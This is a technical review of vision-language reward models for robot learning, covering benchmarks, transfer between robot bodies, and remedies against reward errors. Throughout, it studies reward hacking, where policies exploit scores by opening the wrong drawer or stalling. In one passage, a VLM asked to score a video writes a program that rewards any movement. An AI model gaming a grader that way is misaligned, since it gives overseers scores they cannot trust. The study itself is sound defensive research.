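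Value-order correlation (VOC) measures whether scores rise through a successful video. If five successive frames score 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, one neighbouring pair is out of order, and the VOC, which is the rank correlation between score and time, is 0.9. A model that only counts frames gets a perfect 1. *RoboValue* therefore adds a version that plays the video forwards and then backwards. The frame-counting model gets 1 on the forward half and −1 on the backward half, so its average is 0.

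A third version tests memory with long tasks in which the scene keeps returning to a similar state. For example, a robot has to press a button three times, and the button looks the same after each press. The model has to remember the earlier presses to give the right score. However, the frame counter does well here too, because progress still rises with time.

Kendall's rank correlation, which Robometer's tests use, measures how well a model ranks whole attempts. A failed, a partial and a successful attempt make three pairs. If a model's only mistake is to rank the partial attempt above the successful one, it gets two pairs right and one wrong, so it scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

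Success accuracy is the share of success-failure pairs in which the successful attempt has the higher final score. This is the same as AUROC, except that a tie counts as an error. For example, if two successes end at 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures at 0.7 and 0.2, the success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so success accuracy is 75%.

The hardest test uses the same video with different instructions. *RoboValue* pairs a video of a successful attempt with its true instruction and four false ones, which change the object, the action, the placement or a constraint. For a video of "put the red cup on the tray", a false instruction might name the blue cup. The model passes only if its score rises more under the true instruction than under any false one, which random guessing would achieve one time in five.

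### What was new to the models and what was not

Lee and colleagues' benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 human-checked episodes from 14 kinds of robot. They split their data by task description, so RoboReward was tested on new tasks but familiar robots, since every dataset in the test also supplied training videos.

Liang and colleagues call their test set from three universities RBM-EVAL-OOD, for "out of distribution". They describe it as 976 trajectories of six embodiments (one is the human hand), three of them absent from Robometer's training data. Their breakdown by robot lists only 571 trajectories. Of these, 207 show the unfamiliar robots (two-armed Koch and Trossen robots and the single-armed SO-101), and 328 show a Franka arm, one of the most common robots in the training data, so the benchmark mostly tests how well Robometer judges a familiar robot in laboratories it has not seen.

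*D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduced D&A-Bench, a set of 54 phone videos of a two-armed robot, the YAM, doing 14 tasks that need close attention, such as weighing out exactly 16 grams of coffee beans. Each task's instruction is written in ten different ways.

Only *RoboValue* changes the robot while keeping the tasks the same. It has 2,792 test recordings of 35 two-armed tasks, 15 simulated and 20 real. In simulation, it replaces the standard robot, a two-armed ARX, with a pair of UR5e arms, and in the real world it replaces AgiBot's Genie02 with a two-armed ARX. A separate part of the test keeps the standard robot and changes the scene's appearance, lighting and clutter.

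| Benchmark | What was new | What was familiar or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| RoboRewardBench | Task descriptions | All the robots, for RoboReward |
| RBM-EVAL-OOD | Scenes; three embodiments | Franka, xArm and human hands, for Robometer |
| RoboValue | Robot or scene, compared with the benchmark's standard setting | Whether a given model had trained on either robot |
| D&A-Bench | Recordings and tasks | What the general-purpose models had trained on |

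RoboValue's changed robot differs from the benchmark's standard robot, but it may not be new to the reward model being tested. The ARX, for example, is the standard robot in simulation and the changed one in the real world. Robometer's training data include about 217,000 videos of another AgiBot robot and some of a UR5, so neither setting is entirely familiar or unfamiliar to it.

### Unfamiliar tasks and scenes

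RoboReward-8B had an overall error of 0.665 on RoboRewardBench, the lowest of the 22 models that Lee and colleagues tested. Its error on one two-armed robot was more than twice as large, at 1.394. Always answering 3 would give a smaller error than that if the true scores were evenly spread. Only 161 of the 45,072 training examples came from this robot.

The second arm is only one way in which these videos are unusual. The camera also sees the scene from the robot's own viewpoint, and the tasks involve reaching for towels and unfolding them. The 71 test examples, all from one laboratory, are not enough to show which difference matters most. A familiar robot does not guarantee a small error either. RoboReward-8B had trained on thousands of Franka videos, yet its error was 0.890 on a Franka dataset of making coffee, making toast and sorting dishes, compared with 0.495 for Google's Gemini 2.5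 Pro. General-purpose models were just as uneven across datasets. The error of OpenAI's GPT-5 ranged from 0.283 on one Franka dataset to 1.366 on tabletop tasks with a PR2 robot.

Robometer had a Kendall correlation of 0.64 on RBM-EVAL-OOD, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward-4B and 0.47 for RoboReward-8B. Some of the lead comes from Robometer's larger training set, because its correlation was 0.55 when Liang and colleagues trained it on RoboReward's data.

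These results rank the reward models but don't show how much accuracy each one loses on unfamiliar videos. Measuring that loss would require a comparable set of familiar videos. Liang and colleagues had a familiar set, but they did not calculate the Kendall correlation for it because all its failures were simulated. They did calculate VOC for both sets, and Robometer scored slightly higher on the unfamiliar one (0.94 against 0.92), possibly because those videos were easier.

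### Scoring a written description of the video

General-purpose VLMs have no robot training, so the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar robots, tasks and scenes does not apply to them. However, they tend to judge that the robot succeeded even when it did not. Memmel and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score the video for the task "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a program that measured how much the pixels changed from frame to frame, so it rewarded any movement.

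Their method, Describe and Assess (D&A), uses only prompts and works in three steps:

1. A VLM lists the objects in the scene, using both the instruction and the video.
2. A separate call describes what happens to those objects, without access to the instruction.
3. Another call reads the description and the instruction, writes down what the finished task would look like, and scores each moment against that.

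With Gemini 3.7 Flash on RBM-EVAL-OOD, separating description from scoring helped only when a list of objects was added. Plain prompting had a Kendall correlation of 0.49, and asking for a success criterion raised it to 0.56. Separating description from scoring then lowered it to 0.46, because descriptions written without the instruction often left out the objects that mattered. Adding the list raised it to 0.63.

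The table compares D&A, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with three earlier models. Lower is better in the first results column, and higher in the other two.

| Reward model | RoboRewardBench, mean absolute error | RBM-EVAL-OOD, Kendall | D&A-Bench, Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 1.80 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Robometer | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| D&A with GPT-6 Astra | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

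D&A's lead is clearest on its authors' own benchmark, where even the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.67. On RoboRewardBench, GPT-5.5 with plain prompting and its highest reasoning setting also had an error of 0.63, so a strong general model may not need the extra steps there. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.73 on RBM-EVAL-OOD with D&A and about the same without it. Memmel and colleagues suspect that Google trained Argon on this benchmark, which is public, in which case the videos were no longer unfamiliar to the model.

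D&A-Bench also shows that VOC provides little information about failures. With Gemini 3 Flash, plain prompting had a higher VOC than D&A (0.96 against 0.91) but a much lower Kendall correlation (0.44 against 0.67). A score that rises smoothly through every video gets a high VOC, even when it rises through failures.

When a robot told to measure exactly 16 grams of coffee stopped at 14.8, D&A gave it a final progress score of 92%. That is a sensible estimate of progress, but a policy trained on it would gain little extra reward for adding the last 1.2 grams.

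### The same tasks on a changed robot

*RoboValue* tested 17 models without giving them demonstrations of the tasks. The models include Flora, an open model trained to grade partial outcomes and individual task steps, and general models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The table gives success accuracy and the memory score, both multiplied by 100.

| Model | Success, standard | Success, new robot | Success, new scene | Memory, standard | Memory, new robot | Memory, new scene |
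|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 | 90.3 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 78.0 | 88.7 |
| Flora | 90.0 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 81.9 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.6 | 89.0 | 84.1 | 52.2 | 40.4 | 46.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.1 | 90.8 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| Robometer | 81.3 | 85.4 | 79.1 | 2.4 | −7.6 | −6.2 |
| TOPReward-32B | 59.8 | 71.1 | 59.9 | 90.7 | 92.7 | 90.6 |

Of the 17 models, 13 recognised success better on the new robot than on the standard one. Robometer improved by 4 points and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed level. There is no obvious reason why changing the robot would make success easier to recognise. However, the recordings also differed, and those of the new robot may have contained more obvious failures, which could hide a real loss of a few points.

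Success accuracy was lower in the new scene than on the new robot for 15 of the 17 models, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 11 points lower in the new scene than in the standard setting. The effect was stronger for some models that compare each video with a demonstration from the standard scene. Robo-Dopamine-3B, for example, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 on the new robot and fell to 61.7 in the new scene. New scenes may be harder because clutter adds objects that a model can confuse, whereas a different arm leaves the relevant objects looking the same.

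However, another test measures whether a model rates the true instruction above those of unrelated tasks. Robometer's result on it rose from 82.0 to 91.1 in the new scene and fell slightly, to 79.5, on the new robot.

The strongest models show the reverse pattern on memory. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 12 points on the new robot and Flora lost 9, while neither lost much in the new scene. GPT-6.1 Sol named the step in progress about as well on the new robot (49.8) as on the standard one (47.5), so it apparently had more trouble remembering finished steps than recognising the current one. We can't tell from these scores whether the new body caused the drop in memory scores. The new robot's recordings might differ in length, for instance, which would change how much happens between the frames a model receives.

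TOPReward-32B seems to be the exception, with a memory score above 90 in every setting. But it scored only 25 in the forwards-and-backwards test, against 96 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Its reward mostly keeps rising while the video runs, which looks like good memory when the task is going well. Robometer, by contrast, detected reversals (89.4), but its memory score was close to zero even on the standard robot.

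### Mistakes and attempts to repair them

A robot in training makes many mistakes, so its reward should fall after an error and recover only if the robot repairs the damage. *RoboValue* tested this with recordings in which an operator made an error, tried to correct it and failed. A model passed a recording if its score fell at the error, rose during the attempted repair and fell again when the repair failed. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 31.5% of recordings and Robometer 19.9%, and no model passed more than 38.4%. Guessing the three directions at random would pass 12.5%.

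The models often misjudged the last step. After the failed repair, Robometer's score fell in only 44.5% of recordings, and GPT-6.1 Sol's in 48.4%. A policy could therefore earn reward for making the movements of a repair without fixing anything.

The models were also poor at locating when a mistake happened. Flora, the best of those without demonstrations, was off by an average of 25.5% of the video's length. Always guessing the middle would give an average error of 25% if mistakes were spread evenly through the videos. On the new robot, Flora's error was about the same, at 24.6%, while Robometer's grew from 29.8% to 35.1%.

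The credit for a step can also depend on when the robot does it. In a tea-set task with several valid orders, Robo-Dopamine gave much more credit for placing the cups when that step came last than when it came first. This matters for transfer because a robot with a different reach may use a different order. *RoboValue* ran this test and the repair test only on the standard robots, so whether the results would be worse on a different robot is unknown.

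### When the instruction names something else

Only four of the 17 models passed the altered-instruction test more than half of the time on the standard robot, so most models' weakness on this test doesn't depend on an unfamiliar body. Each middle column of the table shows how often the true instruction beat one of the four false instructions, and the last column shows how often it beat all four.

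| Model | Wrong object | Wrong action | Wrong placement | Wrong constraint | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 80.8% | 95.4% | 88.2% | 99.3% | 69.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.0% | 89.8% | 87.7% | 86.1% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66.5% | 94.2% | 86.1% | 90.6% | 50.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.2% | 94.1% | 86.9% | 90.6% | 46.7% |
| TOPReward-8B | 62.5% | 79.8% | 76.2% | 83.0% | 31.3% |
| Robometer | 54.3% | 84.8% | 71.0% | 72.2% | 29.3% |

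Every model in the table did worst when the object was changed. Robometer scored 54.3%, where chance is 50%, so it barely distinguished the object the robot had moved from one it hadn't. It was much better at recognising a wrong action. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in their drawer experiments.

Changing the robot had a comparatively modest effect. On the new robot, Robometer's pass rate was 28.6% and Flora's was 68.4%, both within about a point of their standard results. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 8 points and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3. In the new scene, Robometer's pass rate fell to 20.3%, the same as guessing.

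The newest versions of Robo-Dopamine, the extreme case, receive a successful demonstration as a reference. They had a success accuracy of 86% to 87% but passed the altered-instruction test about 1% of the time. In more than half of the comparisons, changing the instruction did not change the score at all. These models apparently get the goal from the demonstration and make little use of the instruction.

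The results also help clarify an earlier disagreement. Chen and colleagues found that TOPReward used the instruction better than Robometer, while Liang and colleagues found the opposite on their own videos. In *RoboValue*'s tests, Robometer was much better at rejecting the instructions of unrelated tasks (82.0% against 57.2% for TOPReward-8B), but TOPReward was somewhat better at detecting a changed object.

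### What the scores say about transfer between robots

These results suggest that rewards can transfer between robots. Accuracy in judging whether a task succeeded depended far more on the reward model than on the robot. Across the 17 models, it ranged from 28% to 90% on the standard robot, while the average difference between the two robots was a few points. The lowest figures are for RoboReward, which has only five possible scores and so loses many pairs to ties.

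The evidence supports only a narrower version of the claim. Most models were worse at remembering finished steps on the new robot. Several other abilities, such as telling objects apart, were already so weak on the standard robot that they had little room to decline, so we can't learn much about transfer from them.

*RoboValue* also tested a small range of robot bodies. All of them have two arms with grippers, a camera on the head and one on each wrist. A robot with a five-fingered hand, or with a hook that hides the drawer handle from the camera, would differ more than these do from each other. People always operated the robots, using handheld controllers, and made the errors on purpose. These failures are likely to look more orderly than those of a half-trained policy, which may jam the gripper against the cabinet or wave the arm in front of the camera.

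The benchmark's most important limitation is that nobody used its scores to train a policy. It tests whether a reward model scores a changed robot correctly, but not whether the scores stay correct once that robot learns to raise them.

Liang and colleagues used the reward model Robometer to train policies for two tasks on the SO-101 arm, which was not in Robometer's training data. On average, the success rate was 2.4 times as high as with the best alternative for each task. Memmel and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the two-armed YAM, where training with D&A's scores led to success rates 15 and 45 percentage points higher than training with other reward models.

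But these experiments used recorded attempts of mixed quality, and the scores only determined which parts the policy learned from. The robot never tried new behaviour to find out what scored well. The results support using a reward model to sort an unfamiliar robot's recordings, but they don't show whether a policy trained to maximise the scores would exploit the model's errors.

Memmel and colleagues ran only one experiment with live practice, using a Franka, a familiar robot. Its starting policy kept picking up a toy ice-cream cone when told to put the fruit in a bowl, and succeeded 10% of the time. Practice with D&A, which gave the ice-cream attempts zero reward, raised success to 100% in about 90 minutes. With TOPReward, which scored both objects highly, success ended at 5%. A reward model that recognises when the robot has picked the wrong object can therefore correct the failure, at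 least when the objects are as different as a banana and an ice-cream cone.

### Does accuracy on recordings predict successful training?

Benchmarks like these are useful for training only if a better score leads to a better policy. Lee and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks from the Robomimic suite: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. They compared one reward model at several stages of its training, along with the untrained VLM it started from. For each version, they measured the error on held-out recordings and used its rewards to train policies until the policies stopped improving. The reward model's accuracy and policy performance had a correlation of 0.83.

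On real robots, the reward model that was less accurate on recordings also trained worse policies. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had an error of 0.906 on RoboRewardBench, against 0.665 for RoboReward-8B. Policies trained with Gemini's rewards ended at 10% success on the toy-monkey task and 45% on the drawer task, well below those trained with RoboReward's. Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy on recordings is an effective guide to how well a reward will work in training.

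Other experiments seem to contradict this. Mattson and colleagues found that one reward ranked recordings of an unfamiliar body better than a rival reward did, but the policy it trained failed completely. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, but its rewards made failures involving the wrong drawer more common.

Both findings can be true because an average gives little weight to rare mistakes, while training can make a rare behaviour common. Suppose a test set has 100 attempts, of which 40 open the right drawer, 5 open the wrong one and 55 open nothing. The correct score is 5 for opening the right drawer and 1 for anything else. Model A scores half of the successes one point too low and half of each kind of failure one point too high. Model B scores every attempt correctly except those that open the wrong drawer, which it scores as 5.

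| | Mean absolute error | Average score, right drawer | Average score, wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |

Model B has less than half the error of model A and would rank higher on a benchmark. But a robot trained on model B can earn full reward by opening the wrong drawer every time, while model A gives a strong incentive to open the right one. Fluri and colleagues' theorem shows that this kind of case can occur.

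Lee and colleagues' experiment was unlikely to run into this problem. Their reward models ranged from untrained to fully trained, so accuracy varied widely, and a model that can't recognise the task will obviously train a poor policy. Each scene also contained only one object to pick up, so the models couldn't reward picking up the wrong one. Even a correlation of 0.83 leaves about 30% of the variation in policy performance unexplained. The result is good evidence that a very inaccurate reward model will train a poor policy, but much weaker evidence for choosing between two fairly accurate ones or for assuming that either is safe to optimise.

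The drawer experiment of Luo and colleagues directly compares two such models. Robometer scores well above RoboReward-8B on RBM-EVAL-OOD and produced the larger gain in success, but wrong-drawer failures rose by almost the same amount with both. The overall ranking was therefore a fair guide to how much each reward would help, but it did not predict the increase in wrong-drawer failures. *RoboValue*'s wrong-object test would have been a better warning, because Robometer was close to chance on it and RoboReward-8B preferred the true instruction only 35.5% of the time, with ties in half of the comparisons.

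## Correcting a reward model and adapting it to a new robot

Suppose a reward model correctly scores one robot arm's attempts to open a drawer, but gives a second arm high scores for opening the wrong drawer. An engineer can retrain the model with new data, change how its scores enter the reward, or limit how far training moves the policy. These remedies work on different errors. For example, new data can lower the score for the wrong drawer, whereas limiting how far the policy moves leaves that score unchanged and only slows the policy's shift towards opening that drawer.

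### Adapting the model with new data

The most direct remedy is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller and more relevant set of data. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on RoboFAC, a dataset of about 11,000 simulated and real trajectories that includes successes, failures and corrections. Robometer's rank correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.80, which means it ordered 90 of every 100 pairs of attempts correctly, up from about 72. The average gap between its scores for successes and failures rose from 0.14 to 0.30.

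Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL, the general VLM from which Robometer was built, on the same data gave a rank correlation of only 0.10, so Robometer's earlier training on a million trajectories evidently mattered. Fine-tuning Robometer can also take little compute. Training a small set of added weights on one GPU gave a correlation of 0.79, almost as good as retraining the whole model.

These figures come from stored videos, so they don't show whether the improvement would hold when a policy is optimised against the reward model. They also cover RoboFAC as a whole, with no separate result for robots absent from Robometer's training data. The gain is therefore evidence of adaptation to a new dataset, but not necessarily to a new robot.

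Robo-Dopamine needs much less data for each new task. Tan and colleagues fine-tune it on a single human demonstration and then use it to train a policy on the real robot. The average success rate across eight real tasks, including inserting a block, folding a towel and capping a pen, was 95.2%, compared with 68.0% for training with a success-only reward and 9.8% for copying 50 demonstrations. On three of the tasks, skipping the fine-tuning lowered success from 85.0% to 63.2%, because the unadapted model sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones.

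Tan and colleagues summarise the result as 95% success after about 150 rollouts, or an hour of practice. However, their results table gives the number of rollouts needed to reach 80% of the final success rate, which would be about 76% success. The single demonstration was only for the reward model. The policy started from another 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person stepped in during training to correct unsafe actions. The larger version of the reward model had originally taken 14 days to train on 128 GPUs.

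Robo-Dopamine's original training data probably covered these robots already, since it included 1.1 million samples that the team had collected to match its own experimental set-ups. The experiment is good evidence that one demonstration can adapt a reward model to a new task, but little evidence that it can adapt one to a new robot.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* leaves the model's weights alone and rewrites the instruction. Its method, Demo2Reward, uses three demonstrations in simulation or ten on a real robot, with labels for when each one succeeds. A demonstration provides many test clips, because the video up to any frame before success shows an unfinished attempt. A second VLM looks at clips that the reward model misjudged and proposes a new wording. The system keeps the new wording if it raises

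$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR},$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the reward model correctly rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. The small weight on TPR means that the search cares far more about false rewards than about missed successes.

For the task of placing a can in a bin, the original wording scored 0.749 and the best new one scored 1.007. But a wording that makes the VLM reject every clip would score almost as high, at 1.000, and the search rarely recovers once it finds such a wording. The researchers therefore run the search ten times, with 100 steps each, and keep the best result.

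Demo2Reward's advantage is that it has been tested under optimisation, both in simulation and on the real Franka arm, where it matched a hand-written success test. On four simulated tasks with a Sawyer arm, it raised success by up to 40% over the original wording, while RoboReward's scores produced no meaningful success. Demo2Reward used an ordinary Qwen3-VL as its reward model, with no special training on robot rewards. Neither arm had therefore appeared in reward training, whereas Robo-Dopamine was tested on robots that had.

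The method mainly corrects rewards that come too early. Every demonstration ends in success, so none shows a robot opening the wrong drawer, and the search could select a wording that rewards that mistake. The new wording may also suit only one robot and camera. In one case, the search produced a wording that called a blue stick red, because the way the gripper lined up with the stick made it look red to the VLM. A different gripper could remove that illusion, so an engineer should repeat the search for each robot.

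### Making errors in the progress score harmless

A suitable reward formula can make some of a model's remaining errors harmless. Tan and colleagues begin with a formula that causes trouble, in which the robot's reward at each step is the increase in its progress score, $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. Over a long episode with discount factor $\gamma$, these rewards add up to

$$(1-\gamma)\big[\Phi(s_1) + \gamma\,\Phi(s_2) + \gamma^2\,\Phi(s_3) + \cdots\big] - \Phi(s_0).$$

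The robot therefore earns reward for the time it spends in states with high progress, and may do better by stopping before a risky final step. Suppose an arm has gripped the drawer handle, with a progress score of 0.8. Pulling opens the drawer 70% of the time. Otherwise the handle breaks off, progress falls to 0 and the attempt ends. Pulling is worth 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.10 on average, while holding still is worth 0, so the best policy is to hold the handle forever.

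Robo-Dopamine instead uses potential shaping, with a separate reward for success:

$$r_t = r_{\text{success}} + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

With $\gamma = 0.98$ and a potential of zero once the attempt has ended, pulling is now worth 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1. Holding still earns −0.016 at every step, which adds up to −0.8 after discounting. Pulling is therefore better by 0.7, which is its chance of success. If the model had wrongly given the grip a progress score of 0.5, both totals would be 0.3 higher and pulling would still be better by 0.7.

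The proof by Tan and colleagues assumes that episodes never end, so the engineer has to set the potential to zero at the end of each real episode.

Replacing this formula with one that lacks the guarantee cut success on the three real tasks from 85.0% to 41.3%. As the theory predicts, the robots learned to reach a good enough state and then stall.

However, shaping doesn't protect against errors in $r_{\text{success}}$, and Robo-Dopamine takes that reward from the same model. The reward is 1 when the progress score reaches 0.95. If the model gives 0.97 to an open upper drawer, the robot receives the full success reward for opening the wrong drawer. A progress error can change the best policy only if it crosses the threshold, though errors below the threshold can still slow learning.

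The model made such errors when Tan and colleagues had it classify 180 stored rollouts as successful, partly successful or failed, though it was right about 167 of them. With only one camera view, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 83.9%. Failures involving the wrong object are a particular concern, because the newest versions of Robo-Dopamine hardly responded to changes of instruction in *RoboValue*'s tests. The safest way to use the shaping formula is to take the success reward from a source other than the model, such as a sensor or a person.

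### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty discourages a policy from behaving differently from its starting policy. This helps most against exploits that the starting policy rarely or never produces, such as a fake grasp, because a strong penalty keeps them rare however highly the reward model scores them.

A KL penalty is much less useful if the starting policy already opens the wrong drawer. With a larger $\beta$ in the reweighting formula, the probability of a higher-scoring rollout still rises relative to that of a lower-scoring one, but by less. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves without correcting the reward model's errors. It also slows the increase in successful rollouts.

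Luo and colleagues observed this in their drawer experiments, where wrong-object failures increased with KL divergence at every checkpoint. Their smaller experiments, in which the policy could choose only among 24 noise sequences, included two runs per reward with an explicit KL penalty. The table gives the results of those runs, each tested on 64 attempts.

| Reward | Successes, run 1 and run 2 | Wrong-object failures, run 1 and run 2 |
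|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12 and 10 | 8 and 14 |
| Robometer | 4 and 4 | 54 and 53 |
| True reward | 54 and 58 | 1 and 0 |
| Success classifier trained on labelled rollouts | 55 and 53 | 0 and 0 |

The penalty was the same in every row, so the different outcomes came from the rewards. It was also weak, with a coefficient of 0.04. The KL divergence can't exceed $\log 24$ with 24 choices, so even a policy that always chose the same sequence would have received a penalty of only about 0.13, while Robometer's average score rose by 0.49 in one run and 0.42 in the other. A stronger penalty would have reduced wrong-drawer openings, but only by keeping the policy close to one that succeeded in less than a fifth of its attempts.

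### Lowering the reward when estimates disagree

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same rollout. If they disagree, at least some of them must be wrong, so a pessimistic ensemble lowers the reward:

$$r_{\text{pess}} = \bar r - k\,\sigma$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the models' scores, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $k$ sets the degree of caution. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a related method that reduces the reward when the models disagree or when human annotators rated similar behaviour very differently.

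Suppose five models give scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8 to an arm that waves in front of the camera. With $k = 1$, subtracting one standard deviation from the mean of 0.50 gives a reward of 0.18, which is too low to encourage the behaviour. But suppose the same models score an open upper drawer at 0.68, 0.70, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.72. The reward falls only from 0.70 to 0.69 because the models agree, even though all five are wrong.

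In an ensemble of reward models, the score from model $i$ is the true reward plus two errors, $r_i = r_{\text{true}} + b + e_i$. The error $e_i$ varies between models because they started from different random weights or were trained on the data in a different order. The error $b$ comes from what the models share, such as training videos in which no robot opens the wrong drawer. Disagreement between the models measures only $e_i$, so a pessimistic ensemble can't detect $b$.

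Reward models from different teams can also share an error. Robometer and RoboReward-8B are trained differently, but both start from Qwen3-VL and learn from Open X-Embodiment. On the drawer task, training a policy with either model as the reward made wrong-object failures more common. An ensemble of the two would probably have done the same.

The best-known tests of pessimistic ensembles used language models, and there is much less evidence for robots. If a new robot's body is unfamiliar to the reward models, they may disagree about its successes as much as its failures, and the penalty for disagreement would then reduce the reward for good behaviour.

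Confidence gating applies a similar idea within one model. Robo-Dopamine's optional check for unfamiliar states is an example. Tan and colleagues turn the gap between its two progress estimates, $\Phi_F$ from the starting image and $\Phi_B$ from the goal image, into a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w = \exp\left(-\alpha\left(\frac{|\Phi_B - \Phi_F|}{(\Phi_B + \Phi_F)/2}\right)^2\right)$$

The system multiplies each change in its progress estimate by $w$. With $\alpha = 20$, which Tan and colleagues used in simulation, estimates of 0.6 and 0.5 give a weight of about 0.52, so the change is roughly halved. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.3 give a weight of almost zero, so the system keeps its old progress value. But if both estimates are 0.95 for the wrong drawer, the weight is 1 and the system applies the mistaken change in full. Tan and colleagues did not test this weighting separately from the rest of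 their system, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

### Updating the reward as the policy changes

A reward model that was accurate at the start of training may be inaccurate on the behaviour that training produces. One answer is to collect that behaviour and train the model on it. In *Learning from Failure* (2026), the robot runs its current policy in the real environment, and the system sorts the rollouts into successes and failures. Before improving the policy again, the system fine-tunes its value model, which estimates how promising each state is, on all the data collected so far, including the states that the latest policy reached.

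When the reward changes during training, scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. *FIERCE* (2026) updates its model of progress and failure in stages and trains the policy on fixed snapshots of it, so the reward stays the same between updates. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) focuses more on the initial training, in which its reward model learns to predict the type of failure, the action associated with it, its outcome and whether the robot is recovering. The model then stays fixed while the policy trains, so it can't learn from new exploits that appear during that time.

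Labelled rollouts are the best-tested way to correct wrong-object failures when a simulator can't re-render the scene. Luo and colleagues trained their success classifier on 384 labelled drawer rollouts, 288 of which came from policies in earlier experiments. Some of those policies had been trained against a learned reward, so the classifier's training data included the kind of behaviour that optimisation produces.

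On 20,992 rollouts from before and during training, the classifier scored a success above a wrong-object failure 86% of the time, compared with 37% for Robometer. Multiplying the two scores produced no better policies than using the classifier alone, so the labels account for the improvement.

The labels came from a simulator, but a person could provide them from video. At 30 seconds per rollout, 384 labels would take a little over three hours. Other tasks may need more. For stacking, the researchers trained classifiers on 456 and 2,536 labels. The classifier uses features of the policy's own camera images, so a robot with different cameras would probably need new labels. An engineer who can label only a few rollouts should include the highest-scoring ones, since these have the most influence on training.

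A VLM can provide labels more cheaply, but its mistakes then enter the training data. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, had Google's Gemini compare 10,000 pairs of short clips in about ten hours. They trained policies directly on these preferences, without a reward model, but the labelling errors evidently still reduced performance. Average success on four simulated tasks was 70%, compared with 78% when the preferences were correct. The gap was larger on a sweeping task, at 66% against 84%.

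A reward model can also be used throughout training without being updated. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs to score progress, detect completion and compare two moments in a video. They kept these reward models fixed while fine-tuning π0.5, a large pre-trained robot policy, on simulated tasks that were absent from the reward models' training data.

| Reward used in training | Success rate |
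|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |
| Progress model from *Large Reward Models* | 58.9% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| RoboReward-8B | 53.4% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |

The differences are small, and Wu and colleagues trained only one policy with each reward, so another set of runs could change the order. Summing the outputs of their three models gave 55.3%, no better than the starting policy.

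They also checked whether the rewards stayed accurate after optimisation, which few experiments do. In a test with 80 rollouts, the progress model's AUROC was 0.87 for the starting policy and 0.95 for the trained one. This is encouraging, but the policy had improved by only about three points, so the optimisation may have been too mild to expose serious errors in the reward. An overall AUROC can also hide a particular failure, as Robometer's did on the drawer task.

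Computing time depends on how much text the model generates. Wu and colleagues requested a score every ten steps, or 76,800 times in a training run of 768,000 steps. Each progress score took 0.36 seconds, so the requests would take about eight hours if made one at a time. Comparing two moments took about seven seconds because the model first generated its reasoning, so the same number of requests would take more than six days. On two real robot platforms, they used the progress model only to choose which recorded rollouts a policy should imitate. This raised success at opening a drawer from 47% to 62%.

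### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Error addressed | Data needed | Strongest test so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on failures | Failures ranked too high | About 11,000 trajectories in RoboFAC | Stored videos |
| Adapting to one demonstration | Poor scores on a new task | One demonstration, plus 20 to 30 for the policy | Training on eight real tasks, probably with familiar robots |
| Rewriting the instruction | Success signalled too early | 3 to 10 labelled demonstrations | Training on a real Franka arm, one task |
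| Potential shaping | Errors in the progress score | A reliable test of success | Training on three real tasks |
| KL penalty | Exploits that the starting policy rarely produces | None | Simulated drawer task, where wrong-object failures still took over |
| Pessimistic ensemble | Errors on which the models disagree | Several reward models | Mainly language models |
| Confidence gating | Errors on which two estimates disagree | A goal image | No separate test |
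| Labelling the policy's rollouts | Specific failures, such as the wrong drawer | 384 labels for the drawer task | Training in simulation, with no increase in wrong-object failures |
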